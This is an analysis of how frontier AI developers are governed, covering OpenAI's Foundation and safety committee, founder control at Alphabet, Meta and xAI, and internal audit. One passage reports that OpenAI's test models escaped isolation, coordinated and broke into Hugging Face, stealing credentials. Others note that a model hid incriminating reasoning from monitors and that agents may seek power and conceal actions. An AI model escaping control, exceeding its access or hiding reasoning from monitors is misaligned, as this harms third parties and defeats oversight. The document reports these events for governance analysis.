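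The company also needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell itself, issue more Class N shares or create other stock that votes on directors (except certain shares used in acquisitions). The rule on voting stock will matter soon, because OpenAI's finance chief has told employees to expect a public listing in 2027 or earlier. New investors can dilute the Foundation's 26% stake without weakening its control, and probably already have. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If all that money bought new shares, the stake has fallen to about 22%, worth roughly $190 billion, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 update* (2026).

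Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The other two are Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the SSC, and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. Both are non-voting observers on the company's board. OpenAI says it wanted "to avoid fragmented governance". This is a reasonable aim, because a charity board that met separately and saw only what managers sent it might know very little about the company it controlled. But when the Foundation reviews what the company's directors have done, most of the reviewers are those same directors. They would also decide whether to dismiss one of their own or give up the Class N stock.

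The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, calling the Foundation's control "illusory because there is no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values". The 2023 dismissal is an obvious counterexample, but its quick reversal supports his claim about as much as the dismissal weakens it.

The stake also gives the Foundation, unlike Anthropic's trustees, a reason to care about the share price. A 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation about $19 billion, and in March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Its directors could sincerely believe that protecting the company's value protects the Foundation's charitable work.

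### Evidence from companies that foundations control

Charities have controlled large companies for more than a century, mostly in northern Europe. The Carlsberg Foundation, which controls the Danish brewer, dates from 1876. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of the drug company's shares but 77% of its votes.

These companies do surprisingly well for businesses with no controlling owner seeking profit. Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose, in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), found that foundation-controlled companies listed in Copenhagen performed no worse than the other companies listed there. Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), found that foundation-owned Danish companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other Danish companies.

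Henry Hansmann and Thomsen looked for the reason in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013). They studied 113 Danish foundation-owned companies between 2003 and 2008, and scored each on how far its structure kept the foundation's board at a distance from the managers. Companies with more distance performed better. They proposed that a more distant foundation board sees the business much as an outside owner would. OpenAI has very little such distance, because nine directors sit on both boards.

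Distance also makes it easier for a foundation to use its power. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, its foundation pressed for a faster overhaul of the company's board. The two sides could not agree, and the chair and six other directors announced that they would leave. A similar clear-out at OpenAI would require the Foundation's directors to turn on themselves. (Novo Nordisk has since moved closer to OpenAI's model, because the foundation's chair took over as chair of the company too.)

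This is good evidence that a charity can control a large company for decades without ruining it, but much weaker evidence about safety. The studies measured outcomes such as profit, debt and survival, and did not test whether a foundation would hold back a profitable product because it might hurt people. The Novo Nordisk Foundation stepped in over lost sales. Selection bias probably makes the results look better too, since founders tend to donate companies that are already doing well. OpenAI, which took $122 billion from investors in a single round, is also unlike a business that borrows little and keeps the same managers for years.

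### Which decisions must leave profit out

On safety and security issues, the company's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". A public benefit corporation's usual duty to balance interests therefore does not apply to these issues. Since the Foundation is a stockholder, the restriction should also cover the value of its own stake.

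How much this changes depends on what counts as a safety and security issue. The memorandum does not define the term, and Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not published a definition. Releasing a model with dangerous capabilities surely counts. Computing contracts, fundraising and prices probably do not, even though they largely determine how fast the company moves. The rule also names the company's board and the members of the SSC, but not the officers, who make most decisions about training and testing.

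The rule also does not settle how a director should vote. A director who wants a quick release cannot argue that delay would reduce revenue, but can argue that it would let a less careful rival pull ahead. That argument concerns the mission, and it would be hard to prove in court that the real motive was money.

The memorandum requires the company to publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that includes a promise to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The promise was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, but Not For Private Gain found little indication of how the company regards it now.

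### What the attorneys general can enforce

The memorandum is an agreement between the Foundation and California's attorney general. Either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. Delaware's attorney general set similar conditions. Under Delaware law, she represents the charity's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. Both offices kept the right to go to court if OpenAI does not meet the conditions, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

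The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission for the company or weaker Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense, but would still have to convince a judge to block it. The Foundation must also give notice of any material change to the SSC's authority, and senior company staff must be available to meet with the attorney general's office every quarter.

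These terms are easiest to enforce when the relevant facts are public, such as who sits on which board. The rule that directors consider only the mission is much harder to enforce, because an attorney general would need records of what they discussed. California has at least shown that it is monitoring OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' review of the deal's first year, notes that the attorney general's office announced an investigation after OpenAI's models attacked another company in July 2026.

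A state attorney general can block a charity's biggest decision, possibly for political reasons that have little to do with the charity's purpose. In 2002 a charitable trust whose main beneficiaries were needy schoolchildren tried to sell the Hershey chocolate company, which it controlled. After local protests, Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), found that Hershey's shares rose by more than 25% on news of the sale and fell by nearly 12% when the trustees gave up. They put the cost of the intervention at roughly $850 million. California has local interests too, and the first term of its memorandum with OpenAI is about keeping the headquarters in the state.

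### The Safety and Security Committee

When OpenAI created the SSC in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI (2024) named Bret Taylor, the board's chair, to lead it, and the other directors on the committee were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five senior staff also joined, including the heads of security and preparedness. Altman, the chief executive, was therefore helping to advise the board on whether his own company's safeguards were good enough.

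That lasted less than four months. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported that the chief executive had left the committee that September. Kolter became chair, and under OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company dealt with safety concerns. The other members were D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. Christiano's arrival makes five, assuming nobody has left since. Of the five staff members from May 2024, only two were still in those jobs or similar ones by spring 2025, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

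The 2025 memorandum commits OpenAI to keeping the SSC's power to halt releases and lets the committee require safeguards short of a halt. The company must also sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. That sounds stronger than a power to step in, because the company would have to ask before acting. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its frontier safety framework, describes a looser arrangement in which the company's leaders make the decisions and the SSC oversees them. The framework predates the restructuring and OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell which description is closer to what happens.

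The committee appears to have no staff of its own. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works for the Foundation on overseeing the company, although the Foundation has hired people to run its grants. In May 2026 Taylor testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". Kolter and Christiano can read a technical evaluation critically, which is very useful, but they are two people with other jobs and cannot rerun the tests themselves.

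### The committee's record in 2026

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in the same trial. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. Managers may respect the committee, or it may not have asked them for a major sacrifice. It is hard to tell without knowing which models it delayed and for how long.

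In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of unreleased models, they escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they found a way to communicate, and around 700 joined the attack, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

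OpenAI had seen warning signs. On June 27 its responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. The company's monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on these tests.

The power to halt releases could not have prevented this. The SSC's remit also covers how the company develops models, so it could have insisted on monitoring the tests if its members had known about the problem. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told them. Afterwards OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

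OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, about six weeks after it disclosed the attack. In August, the company said that a significant number of training and testing jobs would stay on hold until they met a stricter security standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, explained that the company had paused certain training for two weeks after the attack and had held back a larger run until August 28. It also rated Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for hacking, which means that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking functions.

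The safety results were mixed. In a test modelled on the July attack, the previous model tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which could make it harder to monitor. Not For Private Gain also complained that OpenAI had promised to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but was instead working out the safeguards when it already had such a model.

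The SSC exists to judge questions like whether to release a model that behaves better but is harder to monitor. OpenAI did not mention the committee in either post. The company can clearly stop expensive work for weeks, at least after a public failure, but outsiders do not know whether the SSC ordered the pause, approved it or heard about it later.

The committee also relies on the staff who assess catastrophic risks. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded their team, Preparedness, at the end of July. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the report and later added OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said that the team still existed, and that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, different people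 handle different risks, but the accounts differ on whether those people are still a team. The SSC needs someone who can still brief it on all of these risks together, and by OpenAI's account Jain can.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC on September 9, six days after Astra's release. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later served on Anthropic's trust. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. The Foundation said he would recuse himself at the center from all model evaluations and from anything involving OpenAI.

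Christiano (2026) explained his reasons for joining in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and described these figures as subjective beliefs that convey roughly how big he thinks the problem is.

Christiano's argument starts from automated AI research, the use of AI systems to do the research that produces the next ones. OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to automate this work fully within 18 months, and Christiano thinks it could take from several months to several years. Each improvement would then make the automated researchers better or more numerous. He thinks six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Developers also train agents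 to earn as much reward as they can, which may lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. Christiano considers recent incidents evidence that this worry is more than theoretical.

Christiano wrote that neither OpenAI nor the wider industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that he was joining because OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". Few directors say this about their company's field when they join, so his resignation would make news, as Bernanke's would at Anthropic. That gives him some influence beyond his one vote on a small committee. He has no vote on the company's board. He also asked the world to judge OpenAI by behaviour that outsiders can verify, a standard that is hard to apply to the SSC while most of its decisions are private.

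### The critics' report card

*OpenAI Report Card* mixes possible breaches of the memorandum with conduct that the memorandum does not cover, so readers need to check its complaints against the memorandum's text.

On board independence, it concludes that OpenAI did the bare minimum by appointing Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. Delaware's terms call for at least two Foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board, and Kolter and Christiano satisfy that. California's terms say that within a year "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", besides the SSC's chair, will serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano does not qualify, and OpenAI has missed a deadline that even these critics think it met. OpenAI's own statement that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation alone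 fits that stricter reading. Adding a newcomer with Christiano's knowledge arguably helps the SSC more than moving an existing director would have, but moving one would have left eight people on both boards instead of nine.

The memorandum requires the company to supply, free of charge, whatever people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. That clause does not mention the SSC. The critics also write that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource the SSC properly, but it does not. If the committee has no staff, the most likely explanation is that the Foundation never asked for any.

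Their charge that OpenAI removed safety from its mission is weaker. A published version of the mission statement did omit the word "safely", but the memorandum ties the mission to the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain, which is critical of the restructuring, graded that term as met. The report card also says the Preparedness team ended just before the Hugging Face attack, whereas the Financial Times reported that it ended weeks afterwards and OpenAI denies that the team ended at all. The memorandum has no terms about internal safety teams.

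The critics have a stronger case about conflicts of interest. They cite evidence from Musk's lawsuit of a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman and D'Angelo held shares, and of Altman's stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, an energy company in talks to sell OpenAI power. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain counted six of the Foundation's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. They include D'Angelo, who was on the SSC when OpenAI last listed the committee's members. None of this clearly breaks the memorandum, which requires most of the company's directors to be independent but lets the company's board decide who counts as independent.

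OpenAI replies that it meets its obligations. In May 2025, before the final deal, OpenAI (2025) answered a petition to California's attorney general by writing that it "is and will remain fully compliant". The Foundation has since said that the attorneys general helped to strengthen its governance, and that it is better off with people who challenge prevailing assumptions. OpenAI mostly has the stronger case on the text of the memorandum. Not For Private Gain reviewed each term in September and recorded no outright breach, but it marked three as potentially unmet, covering the mission-only rule, the independence of directors and the resources the company gives the Foundation.

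OpenAI could quickly fix the last of these. The memorandum lets the Foundation's board settle any disagreement with the company about what the Foundation reasonably needs, and a small technical staff for the SSC would cost very little next to a $190 billion stake. But nine of the eleven directors who would vote on requesting that staff also sit on the board of the company that would have to provide it.

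## The case for leaving control with founders and shareholders: Alphabet, Meta and xAI

Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have no trust or charity above the board. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes at Alphabet, Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% at Meta, and Elon Musk has about 82% at SpaceX. Defenders of this arrangement think it suits a frontier developer better than the newer structures at Anthropic and OpenAI.

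### The argument for founder control

Shared control makes it hard to know whom to blame. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991) that a manager told to serve both stockholders and the community "has been freed of both and is answerable to neither", because he can excuse any failure towards one group as a service to the other. At OpenAI, for example, outsiders cannot tell who ordered the training pause of July 2026. At Meta, Zuckerberg is clearly responsible for AI strategy, and because he owns about 13% of the stock, he loses billions if it fails.

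Founders can also ignore the stock market for years at a time. In their letter to investors before Google's 2004 listing, Page and Brin compared managers who chase short-term targets to a dieter who steps on the scale every half hour. Alphabet's board still quoted that letter in its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) to defend a structure "designed for stability over long time horizons". In a 2023 interview quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk likewise complained of "immense pressure on a public company to not have a bad quarter".

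Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani explained in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016) why investors might accept founder control. A founder may believe in a plan that he cannot prove until it has worked. If investors could dismiss him before then, they might give up on a good plan too early, so he keeps control and they pay less for the shares if they doubt him. Zuckerberg told staff in 2019, in remarks leaked to The Verge, that without voting control he would probably have lost his job in 2006 and the company would have been sold to Yahoo. Yahoo had offered about $1 billion for the company, which is now worth around $1.5 trillion.

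Alphabet's spending also fits the theory. Its experimental businesses lost $7.5 billion in 2025 on revenue of $1.5 billion, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. That year Alphabet also raised capital spending 74% to $91.4 billion and cut share buybacks by 27%. Few boards that feared an investor revolt would have made all of these choices in the same year.

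The same freedom could serve safety, because a founder who wanted to hold back a profitable model could do so without fear of dismissal and without needing a public benefit charter to justify it. Founder control also avoids relying on an untested body. Founders may be wrong, but investors and employees have had many years to learn what those founders want. By contrast, OpenAI's nonprofit board surprised its own investors and staff when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, so if a faction gained a majority of the trust, ordinary stockholders could not vote it out.

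These arguments do not all support the same arrangement. Easterbrook and Fischel wanted managers to answer to stockholders, but supervoting stock protects managers from them. Founder control lets a company wait longer for results, but its managers are less accountable to stockholders than they would be with one vote per share.

The financial evidence favours founders mainly while a company is young. The strong returns that Jay Ritter found for technology companies with several share classes cover only their first three years on the market. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that companies with unequal votes start out with higher valuations than similar companies but lose the advantage within about a decade. Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that founders keep control even as their special insight fades.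 Google has been a public company for 22 years and Facebook, now Meta, for 14.

### Alphabet's committees and Google DeepMind's councils

Page holds 27.4% of Alphabet's votes and Brin 25.3%. Both are directors, but neither has held an executive title since December 2019. If the board dismissed the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, neither founder could replace the directors in response without the other's votes or substantial support from other shareholders. Alphabet therefore depends less on one person than Meta or SpaceX does.

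John Hennessy, a computer scientist and former president of Stanford, chairs Alphabet's ten-member board, which met eight times in 2025. Alphabet says the full board handles AI strategy. The audit committee, which met thirteen times, covers finance and infrastructure, including reliability and computing capacity. In October 2025 the board added a Risk and Compliance Committee for legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. It met once that year. Neither committee's published remit mentions dangerous capabilities or model releases, though the board says the new committee deals with AI risks "as needed".

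The new committee has the same three members as the audit committee: Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington, who have all worked mainly in finance. Hennessy and the Nobel-winning chemist Frances Arnold sit on the nominating committee instead, although any director may attend any committee's meetings. Alphabet agreed to create the separate risk committee to settle a stockholder lawsuit against its directors over Google's antitrust troubles, rather than as an AI measure. Under the settlement, reported in June 2025, the company also agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance.

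Most supervision of Alphabet's frontier research happens below the board. Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, has an AGI Safety Council, led by its co-founder Shane Legg, that studies extreme risks and recommends safeguards. A separate Responsibility and Safety Council, which the division's chief operating officer co-chaired in 2025, reviews research and partnerships against Google's AI principles. If tests show that a model is approaching a dangerous threshold, staff write a response plan, which one or both of these councils may review. Google's Trust and Compliance Council, whose co-chair is Alphabet's chief legal officer, Kent Walker, may also review the plan.

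These councils probably know far more about the models than any director. But their members are executives and staff who ultimately work for Pichai, and Google's published framework gives Alphabet's directors no set role in the reviews. The directors would learn of a disagreement if they asked, or if management chose to report it.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

When Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, founders Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman obtained promises that Google would not put their technology to military use and would set up an ethics board. The Economist's magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that the two sides had also signed an agreement giving the board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. Google never published a list of the board's members.

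The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. They considered a legal form meant for nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had called off the talks, and that Hassabis had told staff the month before. A review board made up mostly of senior Google executives would examine DeepMind's work instead.

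Google has never fully explained the decision, but it probably did not want to give up control of a laboratory that it paid for and increasingly needed. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent wrote off a £1.1 billion debt that year. By then, Pichai had made AI central to Google's plans.

DeepMind's founders could also have refused to sell in 2014, but they had little bargaining power after the sale, because Google owned all the shares and could replace the laboratory's directors. An agreement between a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary gives little protection if the parent changes its mind, since nobody independent can enforce it. Anthropic and OpenAI at least gave people outside the company some of the power to replace directors.

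Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, in 2023 and put Hassabis in charge. In February 2025 it dropped a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons, in a post that Hassabis co-signed. A defender of Alphabet would say that DeepMind got the computing power it needed most, and that a laboratory on a charity's budget would have fallen behind. That may be right. Hassabis now has far more influence over Google's products than he had in 2014, but only as long as Pichai and the board want him there.

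### Meta

Zuckerberg is Meta's chair and chief executive, and he holds more than 61% of the votes, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Under Meta's February 2025 frontier safety framework, researchers and reviewers assess a model's risks. A team of company leaders then approves the model, asks for more testing or requires more safeguards, and the framework does not give the directors a vote.

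Before Meta's 2012 listing, Zuckerberg wrote to investors that the company did not build services to make money, but made money to build better services. He can keep to that without a charity or a trust because no stockholder can make him do otherwise, but he can also abandon it. Barchart reported that at the 2026 annual meeting he described four AI opportunities: better apps and advertising, personal agents, agents for businesses, and hardware.

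### xAI inside SpaceX

xAI began with a public purpose in its legal form. Musk founded it in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a close relative of the public benefit corporation. Fan and Nguyen, writing in spring 2025, examined it alongside OpenAI and Anthropic as a startup that had written a public good into its governance. By then xAI had already given the status up. CNBC reported in August 2025 that, according to Nevada records, the company had dropped it by May 2024. xAI made no announcement at the time, and Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission. A founder who controls the vote can adopt a public purpose and later discard it, so the commitment bound xAI only while Musk wanted it to.

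Musk then reorganised the company twice in under a year. xAI bought X, his social network, in March 2025, and SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and made it a division. SpaceX accounted for both deals as transactions between companies under common control. Musk could act quickly because he was on both sides of each merger and no independent trustee or charity had to consent.

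Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, so he oversees his own technical work both as chief executive and as head of the board. SpaceX's *S-1/A#2* put his voting power after the June 2026 offering at 82.4%, or 82.3% if the banks sold all their extra shares. He owns about 42% of the equity, according to Fortune, so he also has a great deal to lose from a bad decision.

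Bebchuk called the rule that only Class B holders can remove Musk "not common", according to Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. SpaceX also requires other stockholders to take legal claims to private arbitration, and Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) explains that they cannot bring class actions there. To Vima adds that SpaceX has tightened its rules on shareholder proposals. Texas law lets a listed company accept proposals only from holders of at least $1 million or 3% of its stock.

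The Texas Lawbook treats the objections to this structure as serious, but notes that American securities law mainly requires disclosure. SpaceX told investors about the structure before they bought shares. That is a fair answer to a stockholder who complains later, but it does not help people who own no stock and might be harmed by one of xAI's models.

### What shareholders have asked for

In 2026 a Canadian church pension fund and other investors asked Alphabet to have its audit committee oversee AI, including its effects on human rights. They complained that the board had removed civil and human rights from its committees' responsibilities in October 2025. The directors replied that the whole board already oversaw AI, that existing committees could handle particular risks, and that the board had the technical expertise it needed.

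The proposal failed badly, as did every other shareholder proposal at Alphabet and Meta that year. Neither company publishes results by share class, but *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates how other holders voted by assuming that every Class B share, which carries ten votes, was voted with the board, and subtracting those votes. The Meta rows below apply the same method to the totals in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

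| Proposal | Votes for (millions) | Votes against (millions) | Support, all votes | Estimated support without Class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: audit committee to oversee AI | 461 | 11,863 | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet: report on AI misinformation | 1,146 | 11,180 | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet: report on oversight of AI data use | 1,511 | 10,807 | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet: one vote per share | 3,847 | 8,503 | 31.1% | 95.9% |
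| Meta: report on oversight of AI data use | 504 | 4,447 | 10.1% | 32.6% |
| Meta: data protection review of AI chatbots | 328 | 4,629 | 6.6% | 21.2% |
| Meta: publish votes by share class | 999 | 3,964 | 20.1% | 64.6% |
| Meta: end unequal voting | 1,313 | 3,648 | 26.4% | 84.9% |

The last column shows upper limits, because support among everyone else was lower if some Class B holders didn't vote or voted for a proposal. Even so, most Class A votes backed equal voting at Alphabet. The share would be about 74% even if every Class B holder except Page and Brin had also voted for it.

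Even without the founders' supervoting shares, none of the AI proposals in the table would have passed. This supports the case for founder control, because it suggests that ordinary shareholders would not have imposed more AI oversight on these boards if they had been in charge. The proposals were a weak test, though. Their sponsors asked for reports, reviews and a line in a committee's charter, and none asked for a committee that could stop a dangerous model. Most of the proposals concerned data, privacy or false information.

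Outside shareholders do want more power over the company. The Illinois State Treasurer (2026) urged Meta's investors to support publishing votes by share class, and most of them seem to have done so. As many as 56% of the votes outside Class B may also have gone against Meta director John Elkann, who kept his seat.

### When nobody can overrule the founder

If Zuckerberg or Musk wanted to release a model that his own safety staff considered dangerous, the directors could not stop him, because he could replace them. At Alphabet, one founder might restrain the other, which provides some unplanned protection.

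Supervoting stock lets founders resist pressure from investors, but a founder who wants to win a race will not use it to slow down. Freedom from that pressure has not made these founders noticeably cautious. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Page and Brin returned to help Google catch up, though they could have let rivals go first. In February 2025 Brin told Gemini staff in a memo, which the New York Times obtained, that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot".

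Founders do respond to pressure short of a vote. In October 2022, after Meta's share price had collapsed, the investor Brad Gerstner published a letter asking Zuckerberg to cut staff and spend less on virtual reality. Zuckerberg cut 11,000 jobs the next month. But he kept spending on virtual reality, and the division responsible for it has lost more than $70 billion since the start of 2021. Safety staff worried about an unreleased model may have only a disputed test result to cite, rather than a falling share price.

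Stockholders can also sue a founder they cannot outvote. A lawsuit led Alphabet to create its risk committee, and in 2025 Zuckerberg and other current and former Meta directors agreed to a $190 million settlement over privacy failures. Such cases take years and usually come after the harm is done, and SpaceX's investors would find them harder to bring.

Defenders of founder control have a better argument in that the alternatives may not work either. OpenAI's board fired Altman but could not prevent his return, and Anthropic's trust has never publicly opposed the company's founders. If those checks would fail in a crisis, they may do harm by persuading governments and the public that someone is already overseeing the companies.

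A founder would suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else. If Google DeepMind's engineers told Page and Brin that the next model had an even chance of escaping and killing people on a huge scale, the two would very probably stop the project. But the evidence is unlikely to be that clear. More realistically, a test result would be worrying but ambiguous, engineers would disagree about what it meant, and a rival would be a few weeks behind. A second person with the power to say no is most valuable in that situation, and Meta and SpaceX do not have one.

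Milton Friedman, the economist most closely associated with shareholder primacy, thought businesses should pursue profit within rules that the public sets through government. On his view, a founder does not need an internal rival because the law limits what he may do. This position is coherent, but it depends on the government having rules for dangerous models and being able to tell when a company breaks them.

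## The case for risk committees, internal audit and other standard risk controls

Trusts, charities and supervoting stock determine who can replace the directors, but specialists in risk management tend to think that how the company works below board level matters more. However well directors are chosen, they can't act on a failed safety test that nobody reports to them. A clear warning may prompt even a director picked by the founder to act. On this view, frontier developers should copy the controls that banks, airlines and nuclear plants use.

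Those industries built many of their controls after disasters. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators founded an institute that sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each plant and report to its chief executive. American airlines must run a safety management system, with a named executive accountable for it and a confidential way for employees to report hazards. Since the 2008 financial crisis, federal rules have required large American banks to have a risk committee of directors and a chief risk officer.

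### The three lines of defence

Banks usually divide responsibility for risk among three groups of staff, which they call the three lines of defence:

- The first line takes the risks. At an AI developer it would include the researchers who train a model, the engineers who build its safeguards and the managers who want to release it. They are also responsible for keeping the risks down, because they know the product best.
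- The second line sets standards for the first and challenges its work. It would include a risk team that decides which tests a model must pass and questions the results.
- The third line is internal audit, a unit independent of senior management that examines whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

The chief risk officer leads the second line. At a large American bank, this officer must report to the board's risk committee as well as to the chief executive, so the chief executive cannot keep a warning from the board. The committee oversees how much risk the company accepts, questions the chief risk officer and follows up on problems.

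The directors hear from both the chief risk officer and the head of internal audit. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains why they need both. The chief risk officer tells them how large the risks are, and the head of audit tells them how far to trust that assessment, for example by warning that its method is flawed.

With more checkers, directors may tire of overlapping reports from risk staff, auditors and outside testers, and each group may assume that another has covered a gap. Schuett recommends that the checkers share information and combine their reports where they can.

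### The argument for internal audit

Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, starts from the premise that part-time directors depend on executives for information, and that those executives may tell them what they want to hear.

Frontier AI makes this problem worse because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards can fail after release, and there is little historical data for estimating how likely a new kind of harm is. So some of a developer's methods for judging risk are bound to be wrong. Schuett argues that some of these faults will go unnoticed unless it is someone's job to find them.

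Internal auditors could ask why the company skipped a test, or try to predict later test results from early ones to see how well the findings generalise. They could sit in when a model's developers interpret its test results, since developers have reasons to play down bad ones. They could also attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether teams follow the purpose of the frontier safety framework or only its formal requirements.

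Because internal auditors report to the board, directors would get an account that management had not edited. Staff could also raise concerns with the auditors inside the company, which matters when the details are too dangerous to publish. Schuett mentions OpenAI's 2023 crisis, in which directors reportedly felt that Sam Altman had withheld information from them, but he does not claim that auditors would have changed the outcome.

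Schuett concedes that internal audit has three limits. First, it can delay releases. OpenAI spent six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it, and Schuett thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws that delayed the release by further weeks or months. He considers such a delay good for society and possibly for the developer. Second, managers can find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper, so a company also needs outside auditors. Third, few people know both auditing and AI, so a developer would have to train auditors in AI, AI specialists in auditing, or both.

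The shortage of people is probably the most serious of these. Studies of other companies link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but financial auditors can check accounts against an accepted standard, and none exists for deciding whether a model hid a capability during a test.

Schuett also wrote that frontier developers did not seem to have board risk committees, chief risk officers or internal audit. The point about committees is out of date, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet have each created one that covers safety or risk. Large listed companies generally have internal auditors, and the New York Stock Exchange requires them, but these auditors have traditionally checked finances. Extending their work to safety tests would be easier than starting from nothing.

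### Ethics boards

An AI ethics board is a panel, separate from the board of directors, that advises a company on the harm its products might do or rules on particular decisions. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out five choices a company has to make.

| Choice | Main options | Trade-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Advise directors, review releases, assess risks, check risk management, interpret the company's principles, hear whistleblowers | Technical duties need expertise and time that many members lack |
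| Legal structure | A separate organisation under contract, or a group of employees | Outsiders are more independent. Employees get information more easily, but management can disband the group |
| Members | Usually 10 to 20, full-time or part-time | Full-time members would understand the company better but are hard to recruit |
| Decisions | Binding or advisory, with rules on majorities and emergency meetings | Binding decisions probably reduce risk more, and companies are less willing to accept them |
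| Resources | Money, information and outside experts | Management can use direct funding as leverage |

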